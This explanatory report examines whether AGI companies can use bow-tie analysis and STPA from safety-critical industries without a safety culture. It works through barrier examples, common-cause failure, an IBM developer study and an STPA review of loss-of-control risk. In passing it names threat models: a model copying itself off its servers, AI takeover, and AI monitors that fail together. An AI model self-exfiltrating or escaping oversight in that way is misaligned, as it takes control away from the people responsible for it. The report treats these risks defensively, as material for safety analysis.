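# Can AGI companies adopt the risk methods of safety-critical industries without a safety culture?

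## What are these methods, and what is a safety culture?

Safety-critical industries, such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, are those in which a failure can kill people or do lasting damage to their surroundings. Engineers in these industries therefore use structured methods to work out in advance how a system could cause harm and whether its safeguards would hold. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have urged AGI companies to use these methods too. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

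The nuclear industry learned early that good methods give poor protection in an organisation that lacks what it calls a "safety culture". The question here is whether the methods would be worth much to AGI companies without one.

### Finding, understanding and judging a risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO 31000, risk management guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO (2018) offers them as good practice for any organisation but does not allow their use for certification.

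Under these guidelines, risk assessment has three steps. Risk identification means finding and describing a risk, such as the possibility that an AI model copies itself out of the computers on which it runs. Risk analysis means understanding that risk, including how it could come about, how likely it is, and how well the existing controls work. Risk evaluation means comparing the results with criteria the organisation set beforehand and deciding whether to act. ISO lists possible outcomes ranging from doing nothing further to reconsidering the organisation's objectives. Acting on the risk is a separate step called treatment, and one option is not to start the activity.

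Under ISO 31000, each organisation sets its own criteria for how much risk it may take relative to its objectives. A company could therefore follow the guidelines closely and still accept a risk that the people exposed to it would refuse. Partly for this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) borrows the overall structure of ISO 31000 but takes much of its content from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

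Bow-tie analysis is one of the two risk analysis methods that matter most in this report. It is a way to check whether an organisation has adequate barriers around one undesired event. A barrier is a measure that stops a cause from producing the event or limits the harm afterwards. The method puts causes, consequences and barriers in one diagram, where a manager or an auditor can see the gaps.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding ways that complex systems, especially those that contain software, can cause harm even when no part has broken. Such harm can arise when control and feedback between the parts, including people, are inadequate.

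In STPA, a loss is an outcome that the people concerned regard as unacceptable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. An aircraft flying too close to another object is in a hazardous state, and the collision would be the loss. The definition is deliberately narrow because designers cannot control the weather or other pilots, but they can try to keep their own system out of states in which bad weather or another pilot's mistake becomes fatal.

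### Safety culture

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. INSAG expanded on the term in 1988 but did not settle what it meant. The standard definition comes from the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4. It defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention that their significance warrants. The IAEA (1998) later described this definition as widely known, but added that nobody had yet adequately summarised what the principle looked like in practice.

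INSAG's members knew that such a definition is easy to agree with, and predicted that everyone in the industry would respond with "But this is what we do already". They also wrote that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically", which is also the worry about AGI companies adopting them. Since nobody can inspect an attitude directly, they looked for outward signs of it, and ended their report with pages of questions that an organisation could ask itself. All this is based on expert judgement, as INSAG did not compare accident rates at plants with good and bad cultures.

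As a working definition, a safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people in an organisation report problems, are listened to, and can stop work. Four parts of it are observable.

In a safety culture, people report problems without fear of blame. INSAG wanted managers to treat errors mainly as experience others could learn from, and to punish only repeated deficiency or gross negligence, because people hide errors when sanctions are too harsh. One of its test questions is whether staff report mistakes that had no detectable effect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy on raising concerns in 1996, after workers at the Millstone nuclear plant had faced retaliation for whistleblowing. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) lists freedom from retaliation, intimidation, harassment and discrimination among the traits of a good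 safety culture.

Staff also keep what both bodies call a questioning attitude. Before starting a task, they ask what could go wrong and what they would do if it did, and they keep asking even after a long time without problems. INSAG suggested finding out what an operator would do if a step in a written procedure looked like a mistake.

Another element is formal stop-work authority, which lets a worker halt a job without first persuading a manager. INSAG-4 does not go that far, although later usage might suggest it does. It describes individuals "stopping and thinking if a problem arises", and its questions include what staff would do if they saw actions that might reduce safety margins.

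Finally, leaders accept delays for the sake of safety. When a safety concern holds up the restart of a reactor, everybody at the plant can see how the managers respond, and the IAEA report treats that moment as a test of their commitment. INSAG also did not want bonuses to depend on output alone. Under the NRC's definition, leaders and staff "emphasize safety over competing goals", which the NRC identifies as production, schedule and cost.

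### How the proposal reached AGI companies

Researchers had tried some of these methods on AI before anyone surveyed them for AGI companies. In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used fault trees and event trees, which are branching diagrams of causes and consequences, to analyse how a superintelligent AI might take over. Dobbe argued in 2022 that AI developers had yet to absorb decades of lessons from system safety. Koessler and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the broadest proposal in July 2023. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* reviews ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and explains how an AGI company could use each against catastrophic risks, loosely defined as harms on the scale of several million deaths.

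They collected more than 100 risk assessment techniques, starting with those in the standard IEC 31010 and adding others from guidelines, textbooks and conversations with risk managers. They then dropped techniques that deal only with risks to the business or neglect rare but extreme events, along with many developed to assess hardware reliability. Among the rest, they favoured techniques that can handle complicated interactions between events, combine the views of different kinds of people, and help anticipate a future for which there are no data. They included STPA, which IEC 31010 does not list, because it can handle complicated interactions.

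| Technique | What it is for | Strength of recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorting known risks into categories and exposing gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collecting expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Risk matrices | Ranking risks by consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Working forward from possible futures to the risks in them | Recommended |
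| Fishbone method | Working backward from a risk to its causes | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | Showing how causes affect one another | Recommended |
| Bow-tie analysis | Checking the barriers around one event | Recommended |
| STPA | Checking the control of a whole system | Encouraged |
| Cross-impact analysis | Forecasting how one event changes the odds of others | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Spreading routine risk judgements across the staff | Encouraged |

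The two methods that deal most directly with safeguards, bow-tie analysis and STPA, are not in the top group. Koessler and Schuett recommended bow-tie analysis because it is simple and quick, but warned that it can oversimplify. They gave STPA a lower grade, "encouraged," because it takes a long time to learn and apply, and specialists still dispute how much it adds to older techniques. They advised starting with a bow-tie and adding STPA if an issue turned out to be complex. The grades partly reflect the effort a technique takes, so a low grade does not mean that it finds fewer problems.

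One of their exclusions may be out of date. They left out techniques for making sure people perform routine tasks reliably, because no routine task at an AGI company seemed capable of causing a catastrophe if done wrong. They added that this could change if employees began to oversee dangerous AI systems. By July 2026, Anthropic was planning to log all critical AI development work inside the company and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour. Somebody will have to respond to what such a system flags every day, which is the sort of work the excluded techniques are for.

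Koessler and Schuett argued by analogy, with worked illustrations but no trial at a company. They called the techniques "by no means sufficient" and wanted companies to combine them with tests made for AI, such as evaluations of whether a model has dangerous capabilities. They warned that a technique can create a false sense of security when untrained people use it, and that an assessment has value only if its results affect decisions. They left the question of how AGI companies could improve their safety culture to further research.

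### What AGI companies publish

AGI companies mostly publish two other kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A system card describes a particular model, including its intended uses, limitations and safety test results.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) shows how a framework works. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic commits to maintaining filters that block dangerous requests to these models, controls on who is exempt from the filters, and protections against theft of the model. It also recommends that any developer at this threshold "make a strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic misuse by individuals or small teams significantly more likely.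 This is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

Neither the policy's introduction nor its capability thresholds include bow-tie analysis, STPA or any other structured method of hazard analysis. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which it describes as covering how a model's capabilities, the ways it might pose a threat, and the company's mitigations fit together. A bow-tie diagram shows similar information, but a prescribed method would add a fixed procedure that an outsider could repeat to look for a missing cause or a barrier that does not work. Anthropic concedes that, with so much left open, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

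Ziosi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reviewed the wider field in April 2026. They wrote that the application of established hazard analysis and system safety engineering to the most advanced AI "remains comparatively limited". They also found that developers adopt system cards unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

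### Three meanings of "adopt"

For an AGI company, "adopting" these methods can mean achieving three quite different things. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a model copying itself during training. One barrier they suggest is multi-party authentication, which prevents any employee from opening up access alone.

A company can adopt bow-tie analysis just by filling in the document. Its staff hold a workshop, draw the diagram, list the authentication rule as a barrier and file the result. A second way is to use the analysis to make decisions. For example, if staff discover in the workshop that nothing would detect a stray copy, the leadership postpones the training run until there is a way to detect one. A third way is to keep the document accurate over time. If a team under deadline gets an exemption from the authentication rule six months later, somebody has to notice that the diagram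 shows a barrier that no longer exists, and either restore the barrier or correct the diagram and reassess the risk.

Filling in the document takes time from trained people, but it depends least on culture. Koessler and Schuett suspected that it may be "easier and less costly than actually following through". Changing a decision usually takes money or time, so it depends on leaders who accept delay. Keeping the document accurate depends on people who will report an exemption, perhaps one they requested themselves. ISO calls for planned monitoring and periodic review with clear responsibilities, but reviewers can assess only what people are willing to disclose.

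Anthropic's (2026) public log of changes to its policy contains a small real example. In October 2024 the company checked its first year of practice against the policy's text and found several shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the resulting risk was minimal. The company deserves credit for checking and for publishing what it found. But its remedies included changing the policy so that the text was accurate again. It doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed and poorer tests, and noted in the new text that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence.

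## How does a bow-tie analysis work?

*Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) traces bow-tie analysis to Imperial Chemical Industries, a British chemical company that developed it in the 1970s after several serious accidents, most notably the Flixborough chemical plant disaster. Engineers in aviation, mining, healthcare and nuclear power later adopted it, but they had no agreed rules for drawing the diagrams, and many were poor.

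The closest thing to a standard guide is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and the Energy Institute (EI), a professional body in London. *Bow Ties in Risk Management; using the new CCPS-EI book to avoid pitfalls* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018) summarises the book's rules and the mistakes that had made them necessary.

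### Drawing the diagram

Koessler and Schuett sketched a bow-tie for a model that a company has released. Customers' software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), and each customer has a key, a secret code that identifies their account. The company sets rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can make in a given period. The undesired event is that users get around these limits.

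The team writes this event in the middle of the page. Johnson and colleagues define the central event as the loss of control over a hazard, so it comes before the harm. If the team put the harm in the middle, the diagram would have no place to show what the company could still do after losing control.

The causes go on the left. A user could open several accounts to get several keys, steal keys from other customers, or run one key on many devices at once. The team draws preventive barriers between the causes and the event. Koessler and Schuett suggest authentication, rate limits tied to the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), and a cap on how many devices can use a key at once.

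The consequences go on the right. One is that users collect a huge number of the model's answers and train other models on them. Researchers had already done this by 2023, presumably legally. The reactive barriers are automated alerts for abnormal usage, human review of the account's activity, and suspension of offenders.

More thorough versions also record the factors that could weaken each barrier. Koessler and Schuett call these escalation factors, while the 2018 book calls them degradation factors. The team then adds the upkeep that counters them, such as maintenance, training, audits and inspections. The table adds these details to the preventive side of the rate-limit example. The pairing of causes with barriers and everything in the last two columns are illustrative.

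| Cause | Preventive barrier | What could weaken it | Upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One user opens many accounts | Identity check at sign-up | Users buy false identities | Staff regularly try to register twice |
| One user opens many accounts | Rate limit per IP address | Users spread requests over many addresses | Engineers update the rules as evasion changes |
| A user steals other customers' keys | Second login step before a key works | Support staff switch it off for customers who complain | A manager reviews all exemptions monthly |
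| A user runs one key on many devices | Cap on devices per key | Sales staff raise the cap for a large client | Every exception has an expiry date |

The device cap is a real barrier, but it does nothing to stop a user with a hundred accounts, so a team has to count the barriers for each cause separately.

Johnson and colleagues also restrict what counts as a barrier. It must be effective, which means it can stop the cause completely or, on the right-hand side, reduce the harm significantly. It must also be independent of the cause and of the other barriers on the same path, and auditable, so that somebody can check it. An active barrier must also detect a problem, decide what to do and act. An emergency shutdown valve is therefore not a barrier on its own, because it needs a pressure sensor to detect the problem and a controller to decide when to close the valve.

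By the same test, Koessler and Schuett's three reactive measures count as one barrier, because the alert detects, the reviewer decides and the suspension acts. If nobody reads the alerts, none of the three helps. Even when all three work, suspending an account does not recover answers its owner has already downloaded.

Training, competence and audits are not barriers under these rules either, because they keep barriers working but cannot stop an event by themselves. Johnson and colleagues describe a drilling contractor's diagram, drawn without such rules, that had 20 preventive and 32 reactive barriers. The researchers thought managers who saw so many barriers could come to believe an accident was impossible. Under their rules, most paths from a cause to the central event have one to five barriers.

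### When barriers fail together

Companies use several barriers because the chance that all of them fail should be much smaller than the chance that one does. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme example, comparing one safety technique that fails one time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, the ten techniques together leave a one-in-ten-billion chance of disaster, compared with one in 100 for the single technique.

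That proviso matters a lot. Suppose the company in the rate-limit example adds a third barrier against users with many accounts, such as a manual check on large new customers. If each barrier fails one time in ten (an invented figure) and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three at once. The shared cause then occurs 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time. Each barrier also fails for separate reasons 0.09 of the time, and all three do so together 0.09³ = 0.0007 of the time. The total is 0.0107, or about one in 93. All three barriers therefore fail together more than ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though each barrier, tested alone, still fails one time in ten.

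Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind only lowers the chance that every barrier fails from one in 93 to one in 99, because the shared cause is still there. If the barriers were independent, the chance would fall to one in 10,000. With three barriers, halving the share of failures that have a common cause lowers it to about one in 171. In this example, the company would do better to look for what its barriers have in common than to build more of them.

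A hurried team is an example of a shared cause. Suppose the same engineers maintain the identity check and the address limits and carry out the manual checks. When the company brings a launch forward, the engineers postpone testing the software and approve new customers with little checking. All three safeguards weaken in the same week, and the diagram doesn't show why. A budget cut can have the same effect, since it may remove both the person who reviews accounts and the time to update the software.

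Both kinds of pressure have caused barriers to fail in the chemical industry. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, notes that the Bhopal plant in India had many layers of defence. Poor maintenance and flawed design undermined them, and some, including the refrigeration, were turned off because of economic pressure. Before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, deferred and inadequate maintenance had left alarms and level sensors not working. *Advanced Process Safety Barrier Management* also lists human factors and organisational deficiencies as common causes of barrier failure.

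If AI companies use AI models as barriers, those barriers may have another shared cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the risk of having models drawn from the same source write software, defend it and test it. It cites an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running on 23 different models, write 48 versions of one program. They found substantial common-mode failure, meaning that different versions failed together, so running several side by side gave less protection than if they had failed independently. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A company that has one model check another therefore cannot multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

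*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the bow-tie and other tools for AI, found that the public literature on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between events. The one-tenth share in the example above is also made up. For real barriers, someone would have to estimate that share from incidents and tests, and AGI companies have a short record of both.

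### What nobody can tell from the diagram

A box labelled "cap on devices per key" looks the same whether the cap is running, switched off or not yet built. Somebody has to try using one key on too many devices to find out which is true.

Even if the cap exists, it may not work, so safety engineers add information to each box. One common scheme colours a barrier green if it works as intended, yellow if it is partly effective, red if it is ineffective or unavailable, and white if there is no data. White is probably the most useful colour for a new technology, because it lets a team admit that it does not know whether a barrier works. But the colours can be out of date. Johnson and colleagues warn that so-called real-time dashboards can show a barrier as healthy based on data entered months or years earlier.

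AI controls are harder to test than a valve. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many controls for the most advanced AI have no sustained record of use, and they list how to judge whether such controls work as an open problem on which experts lack consensus, so an honest assessor at an AGI company might have to leave much of the diagram white.

Each barrier also needs an owner, and *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties* proposes recording the single person or role responsible for making sure it works. Recording a name does not prove that the person has the time or authority to do this, or even knows they have been named.

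The diagram also doesn't show whether people will use a barrier when it becomes expensive. The same box covers suspending a student who shares a key, which costs the company almost nothing, and suspending a client who pays it millions.

Johnson and colleagues address these gaps with a regular review meeting with operators, maintenance staff and engineers. They ask what has changed in the threats, what condition the barriers are in, and whether the operation can safely continue or should shut down. If it continues, they ask whether it needs immediate repairs or temporary barriers, and how they are prioritising longer-term work. They examine a few barriers in depth at each meeting, so that they cover them all over, for instance, a year. Johnson and colleagues did not want these meetings to "rubber stamp" continued operation. They also complained about enthusiasts who keep refining the diagram,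 because the risk falls only when somebody repairs a barrier, adds one or stops the operation.

In the rate-limit example, the question about shutting down is a formality unless the team has the authority to close the API temporarily, or at least to stop new sign-ups.

### The objection about simple chains

According to Koessler and Schuett, a more basic limitation is that a bow-tie treats each path from cause to event to consequences as independent of the others. They therefore consider it unsuitable for risks such as competition between AI companies, where each company's moves change what the others do.

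The problem arises even with rate limits. If the company makes it much harder to open a second account, existing accounts become more valuable to thieves. The barrier against one cause then makes another, account theft, more likely, and the standard diagram has no line to show this effect.

Leveson, who helped invent STPA, objects more broadly that the bow-tie and other older tools assume accidents begin when a component fails or conditions drift in a way that makes one fail. But software often causes harm while working exactly as its developers intended, because they misunderstood the situation in which it would run. For example, a limiter that counts requests can work perfectly without stopping a user from asking for extremely long answers. Somebody could add this cause to the diagram, but they would have to think of it first.

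Defenders of the method say it makes no such assumption about how accidents happen. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method* treats the diagram as a summary of the controls an organisation relies on, "whatever the causal mechanisms involved". On this view, the diagram is meant to communicate how the organisation controls a major hazard.

In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) makes a related defence of the Swiss cheese model, which pictures an organisation's defences as slices of cheese and their weaknesses as holes. Leveson had called it a reinvention of an older model in which accidents unfold like a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins replies that the fall of the first domino is enough to bring down the last, whereas when one barrier fails, the next normally holds, so an accident happens only if every barrier fails.

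I think Hopkins is right to reject the comparison with dominoes, and his point also applies to bow-ties. But he concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest. He also writes that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, for reasons that lie in the organisation. Rejecting the comparison therefore doesn't solve the problem of barriers failing from a shared cause.

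If a bow-tie is only a summary of known controls, it can be no more complete than the knowledge of the people who drew it. Koessler and Schuett, citing earlier research, warn that the method may often make existing knowledge explicit without generating anything new. That is still useful when the knowledge is spread over five teams, but a company needs another way to find causes that nobody has thought of. Koessler and Schuett suggest building the diagram on causes found with the fishbone method and causal mapping, and keeping STPA for complex issues.

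*Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties* proposes treating each barrier in a bow-tie as a function that depends on other functions. An alarm, for instance, depends on maintenance and on the alertness of the person who hears it. An analyst could then trace how one lapse affects several barriers. According to the paper, combining this model of dependencies with a bow-tie is difficult because the model, unlike a bow-tie, is not easy to understand. The method is still a proposal and has no record yet of preventing accidents.

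### Thirty-five developers draw bow-ties

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens when AI developers draw these diagrams. The study is based on interviews with 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team. All of them worked on AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools. IBM is not an AGI company in the sense used here, so the study is better evidence of how AI developers use the method than of how OpenAI or Anthropic would.

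Before the interview, each developer rated how relevant different risks were to their product. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random and asked the developer to rank them and explain the order. The developer then chose a risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a bow-tie for it, following Koessler and Schuett's description. The whole interview took about an hour, which supports the claim that the method is quick to use.

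When explaining their rankings, 14 developers mentioned how well the agent did its task, 13 whether people would adopt it, 12 failures once it was in use, 11 regulation, and nine business objectives. One developer ranked the risk of the agent exploiting users' trust low because it was "much longer along the road map". Developers also tended to rank a risk higher if they did not yet understand how to reduce it, and lower if they felt confident in their system. They paid little attention to harms further from the product, such as job losses. Commercial pressure shaped many of these priorities, as it may at AGI companies.

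The bow-ties gave the researchers a detailed list of barriers, which they called controls. The counts below are for developers who mentioned each type.

| Type of control | Developers, out of 35 |
| --- | --- |
| Fixing the agent's workflow, responses or output format in advance | 15 |
| Checking the agent's actions or outputs, often with another model | 14 |
| Standard software practices, such as backups, monitoring and testing | 14 |
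| Showing users the agent's steps, sources or limits | 13 |
| Filtering the data that goes in or out | 11 |
| Controlling which data and tools the agent may access | 9 |
| Narrowing the choice of tools or how the agent uses them | 8 |
| Having a person approve or revise actions | 7 |

Many of these controls make an agent safer by reducing its autonomy. One team had replaced an adaptable system with a predefined workflow, and another found that its product became less valuable as the team limited the agent's tools. Some entries would also fail Johnson and colleagues' test for a barrier. For example, a notice that the AI can make mistakes doesn't detect or stop anything, and a developer who had used a disclaimer called it "a crappy solution".

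It was often unclear who was responsible for a risk. Fifteen developers described having limited control over risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to be outside their job. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw. The team responsible for the tool did not treat the flaw as a priority, so the developer's team had to find a workaround. A bow-tie analysis would assign that flaw to people who were not taking part in the analysis.

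The developers also had few good ways to tell whether their controls worked. Ten struggled to assess the risks, often because they had no reliable set of correct answers to test against. A developer of a legal and compliance agent said there was "almost no way" to call an answer correct or incorrect. Others doubted that standard tests resembled real use. Thirteen said the field was too new to have mature controls.

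These are self-reports from one company, and three of the researchers who coded the interviews worked there. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already dealt with such risks, so the average developer may well know less. The researchers used the bow-tie to gather information and did not test whether drawing one changed a product or prevented an incident.

Still, the developers recognised the weakness that the shared-cause calculation describes. Seventeen of the 35 worried that their controls were inconsistent, because many of those controls also ran on language models. One said that adding such a control meant "introducing another point of failure".

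## How does STPA work, and what has it found about AI companies?

STPA is meant to find causes that a team drawing a bow-tie diagram would not think of. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for engineers who want to use it on a real project.

### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson and Thomas accept that looking for broken parts worked well for older electromechanical systems, whose parts affect one another in known and direct ways.

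Their examples of where it falls short include the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as very sensitive sensors on the legs detected a landing. The sensors also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and turned off the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though no part of the spacecraft had failed.

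Leveson's premise is that accidents come from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. She uses "control" broadly, to include an automatic brake, a pilot, a company rule and a government regulation. Engineers decide which limits the system must stay within, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and then study how the control that keeps it there could be inadequate, whether because a part breaks or for another reason.

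According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, information about its state, and a model of how it behaves. For a person, the model is a set of beliefs. Leveson argues that accidents often happen because the controller's model does not match the actual process.

Feedback keeps the model accurate, and fixing the feedback can be better than fixing the part that broke. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly at the nose as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. According to Leveson and Thomas, the best solution was to change the simulator's software rather than buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

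### Losses and hazards

The following example is invented, but AGI companies regularly make decisions like it. A release committee approves or halts the release of a new model to customers based on the results of evaluations, which test the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards.

The first step in STPA is to agree on which losses the analysis should prevent, such as deaths, pollution, leaked information or lost business. Suppose the company lists two losses: people die or are injured because of the model, and customers lose a service they rely on.

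The analysts then identify hazards. The main one here is that customers can use a model with a dangerous capability that its safeguards do not cover. This hazard might exist for months before anybody exploits the capability, which gives the company time to notice and respond.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in them. "The company releases an unsafe model" is a poor description of a hazard because it leaves open what would make the model unsafe. They also leave causes out of this step, because analysts who write "the evaluation team has too few staff" might overlook other causes of the same hazard.

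STPA turns a hazard into a constraint by reversing it. For example, whenever customers can use a model, its safeguards must cover its dangerous capabilities. If they don't, the company must detect this and restrict the model before anyone comes to harm.

Management, regulations or customers may define the losses. If management defines them alone and lists only harm to the business, the company can carry out every later step correctly without considering the people outside it.

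### The control structure

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In the example, the company's leadership is at the top and sets the launch date and the testing budget. Below it, the release committee can approve a model, halt it or order more tests. Evaluation staff test the model and report to the committee. A product team follows the committee's orders to release the model to customers or withdraw it.

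An arrow from the committee to the product team means only that the committee can send an order, not that the team will obey it. The analysts consider later what happens if the team doesn't obey.

To work out what feedback a controller needs, they start from its responsibilities.

| The committee's responsibility | What it must know | Feedback it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a model only if its safeguards cover its dangerous capabilities | What the model can do, and which safeguards held | Evaluation results for each capability |
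| Wait if the evidence is too weak | How much of the planned testing is complete | A list of shortened and cancelled tests |
| Halt a released model if its safeguards become inadequate | How people use the model, and what has changed since approval | Incident reports, and notice of every change to the model or its safeguards |

A list of cancelled tests is much easier to leave out than the evaluation results, which the committee could hardly meet without.

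Google's engineers have often found gaps of this kind in their own software. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most developers design commands carefully but spend less time, or none, on feedback. In one Google analysis, a four-box diagram was enough to show that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

### Unsafe control actions

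In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each command could lead to a hazard. Somebody could fail to give the command, give the wrong one, give it at the wrong time, or let it apply for too long or too short a period.

| | Approving a model | Halting a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The committee does not approve an update that repairs a safeguard, so the weaker version stays in use | The committee does not halt a model after tests show a dangerous capability that its safeguards do not cover |
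| Wrong | The committee approves a model with such a capability | The committee halts the public chatbot but leaves the same model available to business customers |
| Badly timed | The committee approves a model before all the results arrive | The committee halts a model weeks after the first warning |
| Wrong duration | An approval stays in force after engineers have changed the model | The committee lifts a halt before anyone has retested the model |

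The analysts turn each entry into a requirement, such as "the committee must not approve a model before it has the results for every dangerous capability". They do not yet ask why a requirement would be broken, or whether the company already guards against that.

The procedure is most useful for finding cases like an approval that stays in force after the model has changed. Suppose the committee approves a model in March and engineers change it in June, with no meeting where somebody might object. A team that only brainstormed bad decisions could easily miss this, because nobody makes a decision about the release in June.

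But the table can cover only the commands in the diagram. If the chief executive can release a model with a phone call and the diagram leaves that out, the analysts will never ask what happens when the call comes too early. The people who know about such calls therefore have to be willing to mention them.

### Loss scenarios

In the last step, the analysts work out why an unsafe control action could happen, and how a correct command could still fail to prevent harm. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published in 2024 by the computing association USENIX, Google's reliability engineers describe four places to look for causes. In the example, the committee could misjudge good evidence, or receive poor evidence or none. Its order might not reach the product team, or the team might receive it but carry it out badly.

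In one scenario, the committee approves a model with a dangerous capability that its safeguards do not cover. The leadership has announced a launch date. Training finishes four weeks late but the date does not change, so the evaluators have two weeks for testing instead of six. They test three of the five capabilities on their list and make fewer attempts at each. They write "no dangerous capabilities found" in their summary, and the committee concludes that the model has none and approves it.

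Suppose the model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt. Evaluators would see at least one success about 95% of the time with 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but only about 40% of the time with 50 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If they see none, the summary is the same in both cases, so it is easy to underestimate how much the evidence has weakened.

The feedback can also be late. Suppose the evaluators finish testing a fourth capability five days after the vote, and the results are bad. If nobody has the job of reopening an approval, the model stays on sale.

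Everyone in this scenario followed the rules, and every test worked. The scenario therefore suggests changing the process, although an investigator looking for a failure might blame the evaluators for being slow or the committee for being careless. The summary should list every test the evaluators dropped and the number of attempts they made. A bad late result should suspend the approval automatically, and the launch date should move when testing starts late. Moving the date costs money, so that change depends on the leaders who set the date.

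A bow-tie diagram would show "pre-release testing" as the same single box whether the testing lasted two weeks or six. The pressure to rush tests is real, which is why Anthropic doubled the interval between its evaluations.

Google had a significant outage in 2021 that followed a similar pattern. An automatic tool reduced the computing resources reserved for services that seemed not to need them. It received figures that were too low for one critical service and, working as designed, scheduled a large cut. Google's engineers had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could step in, but according to the USENIX article, nobody was notified of the pending cut, so it went ahead and caused the outage. Holthaus, describing what seems to be the same incident, writes that no engineer was monitoring the indicators of the coming change.

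### A generic AGI company, seen from outside

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues used public documents to apply STPA to a generic AGI company that uses its own AI models to write code. They say control is lost when people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. They decided against bow-tie analysis partly because control might be lost gradually, with no single event to put in the middle of the diagram.

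They used STPA to look for unsafe commands and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look at how ordinary variation in people's work could add up to harm. Their main findings about governance came from a third method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which is related to STPA. In STECA, analysts examine an early written plan of how a system should operate and check whether each controller has what it needs, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

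AGI companies do not publish such a plan, so the researchers wrote one. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with system cards, risk reports and laws in force. They assumed the company followed any practice that was universal in the industry. When the documents lacked anything else the plan needed, they recorded a gap rather than guessing. The resulting control structure had 21 rows, in which they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

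The documents were fairly detailed about technical controls but gave much less detail about who sets the rules. Four control actions had no named person, role or team to carry them out: keeping the access policy up to date; reporting incidents; using the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model; and assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter. Companies already have a legal duty to do the last of these.

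The lack of a named person matters most for the authority to pause. In the release example, it would make it more likely that no one orders a halt. If three executives each believe that one of the others has this authority, all three can see the same alarming result and wait.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents describe mechanisms that enforce limits on what an AI model may do, but do not identify who writes those limits or keeps them current. Staff could grant many exceptions, each reasonable on its own, without anyone reviewing their combined effect.

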